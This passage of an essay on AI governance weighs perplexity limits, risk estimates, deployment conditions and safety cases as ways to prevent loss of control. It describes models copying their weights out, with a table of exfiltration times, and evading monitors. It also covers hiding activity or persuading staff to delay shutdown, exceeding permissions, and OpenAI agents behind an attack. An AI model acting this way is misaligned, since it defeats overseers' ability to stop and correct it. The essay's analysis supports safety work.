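
These small differences compound over a long text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a typical 100-token passage of real code about three million (e^15) times as probable under the model.

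### Comparing scores between companies

Inside one company, perplexity is probably the most reliable measure of general ability available. A computer calculates it without a human grader or a pass mark. Pretraining directly rewards a model for predicting the next token, so evaluators don't have to hunt for the prompt that brings out its best performance. Developers can also estimate the loss before a large training run, usually by fitting a curve of the form

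L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

to smaller runs. L is the log-perplexity, C is compute, E is the part of the loss that no model could remove because the text itself is unpredictable, and A and α describe how efficiently the developer's method uses compute.

Scores from different companies are harder to compare, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with −ln p summing to 200 over the file for both. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That gap is bigger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though neither model predicts the file any better. Dividing the total by the number of bytes instead gives both models the same score, about 0.29 bits per byte.

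Suleyman suggested using bits per byte for future comparisons, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft didn't need it for MAI-Base-2, because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test data. The model's log-perplexity was 0.819, which Suleyman described as roughly similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If his earlier claim about compute is also right, the two models scored about the same despite a fourfold difference in compute, which is a point in favour of perplexity.

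Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test data a special case. A shared test would need data that every company could use and none had trained on, and OpenAI's competitors may not want to rely on a sample of OpenAI's code. The sample may also distort OpenAI's own trend. Developers have emphasized code more in recent models, so the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the recent improvement on this test comes from the choice of data. thezvi adds that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published scores may not correct for this.

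The best evidence against Ord's concern comes from models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 such systems on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed whichever one he used. This doesn't rule out the problem in OpenAI's series, but it makes a large distortion less likely.

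If the limit were binding, a company close to it would benefit from a worse score. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model assigns zero probability to some real tokens, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble catching a developer that left most code out of pretraining and taught it to the model afterwards.

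### How well perplexity tracks ability

thezvi points out that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet models improved greatly over most of that period, for example on AISI's longer software tasks. Much of the improvement came after pretraining, when developers taught models to reason at length before answering. Pachocki acknowledges that this kind of reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A limit set just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would therefore have allowed most of that progress.

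Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would leave. He fitted the equation

ECI = a + bℓ + ct,

where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (a score that combines many benchmarks), ℓ is the base model's log-perplexity and t is the release date. The coefficient c shows how fast ability rises when perplexity stays the same. It came to 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at a fixed perplexity was thus 52% as fast. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

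Ivanov is unsure that the estimate of a slowdown of half would hold. The 19 models span only 18 months, and under a cap, companies would move money and staff from pretraining into the methods still open to them, so the true slowdown could easily be smaller. He also notes that a slowdown of half may be worth having. But a company or regulator that wanted to keep models below a given level of ability could not do it with perplexity alone.

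An average over many tokens can also hide the errors that matter most. In a text of 10,000 tokens, one token that a model gave a one-in-a-million probability adds only 0.0014 to the log-perplexity. If the text is a program, getting that token wrong may stop it from running. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers for the point that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Evading control could depend on a few decisive steps, and a good average is weak evidence that a model would get those right.

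Equal steps in perplexity also don't mean equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an earlier essay, compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. One reason, according to Pachocki, is that nobody knows the floor, E in the formula above. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only 13% if it is 0.3. He expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

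This makes the recent trend hard to interpret. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The models' abilities may not have sped up by the same factor. METR used benchmark scores to estimate a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic. The companies are different, but the contrast suggests that the choice of measure can strongly affect how large an acceleration appears.

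### A number whose consequences nobody knows

Perplexity gives evaluators the measurement that an outcome-defined threshold lacks, but they don't know which dangers go with which scores. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the same point more bluntly in a reply that thezvi quotes: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear at 0.68–0.70 either, and he warns that today's tests may not cover them.

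This is also his best argument for the measure. A test battery can only cover abilities that someone has thought to test, while perplexity could give some warning of others. Perplexity has also stayed useful for longer than any benchmark. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most modern benchmarks would have been uninformative about GPT-2. So perplexity is precisely defined and still has some of the breadth that makes outcome-defined thresholds attractive.

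Someone still has to choose the number. Suppose models become able to evade control at some log-perplexity between 0.76 and 0.60, with every value equally likely. A limit of 0.70 would then have a 38% chance of being too late, and a limit of 0.74 a 12.5% chance. These percentages come entirely from the assumed range. OpenAI can't use its past scores to find a better range, because none of its models is known to have been able to evade control. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date for one.

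The time left to choose may be short. At the pace since February, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier pace.

Researchers and companies have shown more interest in the proposal than commitment to it. Microsoft promised to share its pretraining progress, as measured on a common test. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity natural to track and set limits on. A colleague of hers, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure it was the right metric but thought it much better than compute. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations. thezvi complains that Anthropic hasn't named a concrete alternative, but notes that securities law may prevent it from publishing comparable figures so soon after its stock-market listing.

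In a statement of 30 November, OpenAI said the most promising basis for shared thresholds was perplexity "used alongside other evaluations". Those evaluations would have to cover what happens after pretraining, so the difficulties with proxy tasks would return. Perplexity is best suited to deciding when a company has to stop and examine a model. A low enough limit would trigger that examination before anyone had evidence of danger, but it would also cause some unnecessary pauses.

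### An explicit limit on risk

A limit on risk keeps the outcome and adds a probability, so it tracks the outcome by definition. California could set such a limit by replacing "foreseeable and material" in its definition of catastrophic risk with a figure, such as a chance of one in 10,000 per year for each developer. The limit would have to account for the number of developers, because ten companies that each ran a risk of one in 10,000 would together run a risk of about one in 1,000.

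The probability of loss of control is hard to estimate because the usual sources of evidence are weak. Aviation regulators can count crashes, but the record of AI models without a catastrophe is too short to be informative. If one expert thinks each new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks the chance is 0.1%, the first would expect ten models to pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, and the second about 99% of the time. Such a record is only 1.1 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first, although the two estimates differ tenfold.

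A developer could instead build up the probability from parts, as modellers do for cyberattacks. For one deployment over one year, it might estimate:

- a 10% chance that the model is able to evade control,
- a 1% chance that it tries, if it is able to,
- a 10% chance that the defences fail, if it tries.

The three estimates multiply to one in 10,000, which just meets the limit. But if each could be five times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about one in a million to more than one in 100. The extremes are unlikely because errors in different directions would partly cancel. But even if only two of the estimates were five times too low, the risk would be one in 400.

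Tests can inform the first and third estimates, and propensity tests give some idea of the second. Experts would have to fill in the rest. Their forecasts can be badly wrong even about things that are easy to check, as they were before METR's first trial with programmers.

Regulators could test forecasters by having them predict smaller events that happen often enough to score, such as how many times a company's agents will exceed their permissions next quarter. Forecasters who do badly probably shouldn't be setting probabilities for catastrophes, though skill at predicting smaller events may not carry over to catastrophes.

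Even an unreliable estimate can help reviewers find out why they disagree. If one reviewer estimates a risk of one in 10,000 and another estimates one in 100, they can compare the parts of their estimates and discover, for instance, that they agree about the model but disagree about the defences. Under California's present wording, they might disagree just as much without finding out why. However, a company might treat its estimate as a measurement and stop asking how wrong it could be.

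### Conditions on a deployment

The substitutes so far try to describe a model or the harm it might do. A developer could also set conditions on what a model may access and how quickly people can stop it. In the earlier notation, this replaces the open-ended set of situations W with one situation the developer has chosen. For loss of control, Stix and colleagues recommend starting with access and permissions.

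Some of these conditions are fairly easy to check. A company might promise that a model has no payment card, can't create accounts or passwords, and can connect only to listed addresses. An auditor can read the settings and then try to get around them.

A stop-time condition might require operators to end all of a model's activity and cancel its passwords within ten minutes. The company should count those minutes from the first unauthorised action, because people can take much longer to notice the action than to respond to it. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were responsible, and a count that started at discovery would have left out that week.

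The right time limit depends on what the model could do in the meantime. For example, it might try to copy its own weights to an outside server. At one byte per parameter, the weights of MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, would take up 2.8 terabytes.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 6.2 hours |
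| 10 gigabits per second | 37 minutes |

A team that reliably stops a model within an hour would prevent it from copying all its weights at one gigabit per second, but not at ten. The company could meet its goal with a faster team or a slower connection, and it can measure both. A model that compressed its weights to half the size would need only half the time, so the company should leave a margin.

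Evaluators can practise stopping a model far more often than they could test a real escape. By the rule of three, 60 successful drills in a row would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 5%, but only for conditions like those of the drills. Staff may respond more slowly on a holiday weekend, and a model trying to avoid shutdown may hide what it is doing or persuade someone to delay. It would be better to hold some drills without warning and to have people or models play a system that resists.

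For the deployment they cover, such conditions come closer to the EU's definition of loss of control than any capability score does, because that definition includes whether people can shut a model down. They give almost no assurance outside that deployment, because they don't cover stolen or published weights, and a customer may give the same model far more access than its developer did. They may also fail gradually as people come to depend on a system. A hospital or power company might be able to switch off a model within ten minutes but decide not to, because too much else would stop with it. A realistic drill would check whether the organisation can keep working with the model off.

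### Making the developer prove that safeguards work

Under OpenAI's statement of 30 November, a developer would also have to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each successive threshold. Pachocki's post similarly calls for developers to draw up shared norms for evaluating models in the 0.68–0.70 range and to "red-team" their safety cases (have people try to find flaws in them) by the time anyone first uses such a model.

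Who bears the burden of proof changes the result when the evidence is weak. Suppose the evidence leaves a 10% chance that a model could evade its developer's control. If critics have to show that the model is dangerous, they fail and the developer proceeds. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, with at most a 1% chance of being wrong, it fails and has to stop or improve its safeguards. The developer also has the best access to the evidence and the money to collect more, so it makes sense to give it the burden.

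The proof still requires measurements, which have their own difficulties. OpenAI believes the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, which is roughly how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposes a score that multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of acceptable behaviour it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

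Two monitors with the same score can have quite different consequences. Suppose a model completes a million sessions and misbehaves in 100 of them:

| Monitor | Catches | Correctly leaves alone | Score | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | 10 | About 100,000 |
| B | 82% | 99% | 0.81 | 18 | About 10,000 |

Staff couldn't carefully review 100,000 false alarms, so monitor A might protect a company less in practice even though it misses fewer cases. A requirement to score at least 0.8 would treat the two as equal. To know whether either monitor is good enough, the company would also have to estimate how often the model misbehaves and how much harm a missed case could do, the same quantities that made a limit on risk hard to apply.

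A monitor's score also depends on the examples of misbehaviour used to test it. Evaluators can tell a model to evade the monitor, as OpenAI did with Astra, but they can't be sure that a model evading it without being told to would do so in the same ways. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to degrade further in the 0.68–0.70 range, while models get better at recognising evaluations. If he is right, the evidence for safeguards will be weakest at about the point where his proposal would require it.

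The burden of proof therefore moves much of the measurement problem to the safeguards. This is an improvement in some ways. "This monitor catches attempts to copy files from these servers" is a much narrower claim than "this model could not evade human control", and evaluators can attack the monitor many times without letting a model out of their control, then repair it when an attack succeeds. However, a complete safety case needs a set of such claims and an argument that together they cover every serious route to losing control.

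If a rule applies before training, evaluators can't yet test the model, so the developer can only forecast its abilities and test the safeguards on weaker models. Perplexity is helpful because the developer can forecast it and then measure it throughout training. The developer could pause the run when perplexity reached an agreed limit and update its safety case with tests of the partly trained model. It would need security around the training run from the start, because some of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 happened during training and evaluation, before release.

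Someone also has to decide whether a safety case is good enough. Reuters noted that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards will take some judgement. If each company judges its own case, a company with lower standards can keep going while a more careful one pauses, which OpenAI says it wants to avoid. An outside judge would need to see the company's evidence, including details of how it trains its models and what its monitors look for. The company may not want the judge to publish them, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.
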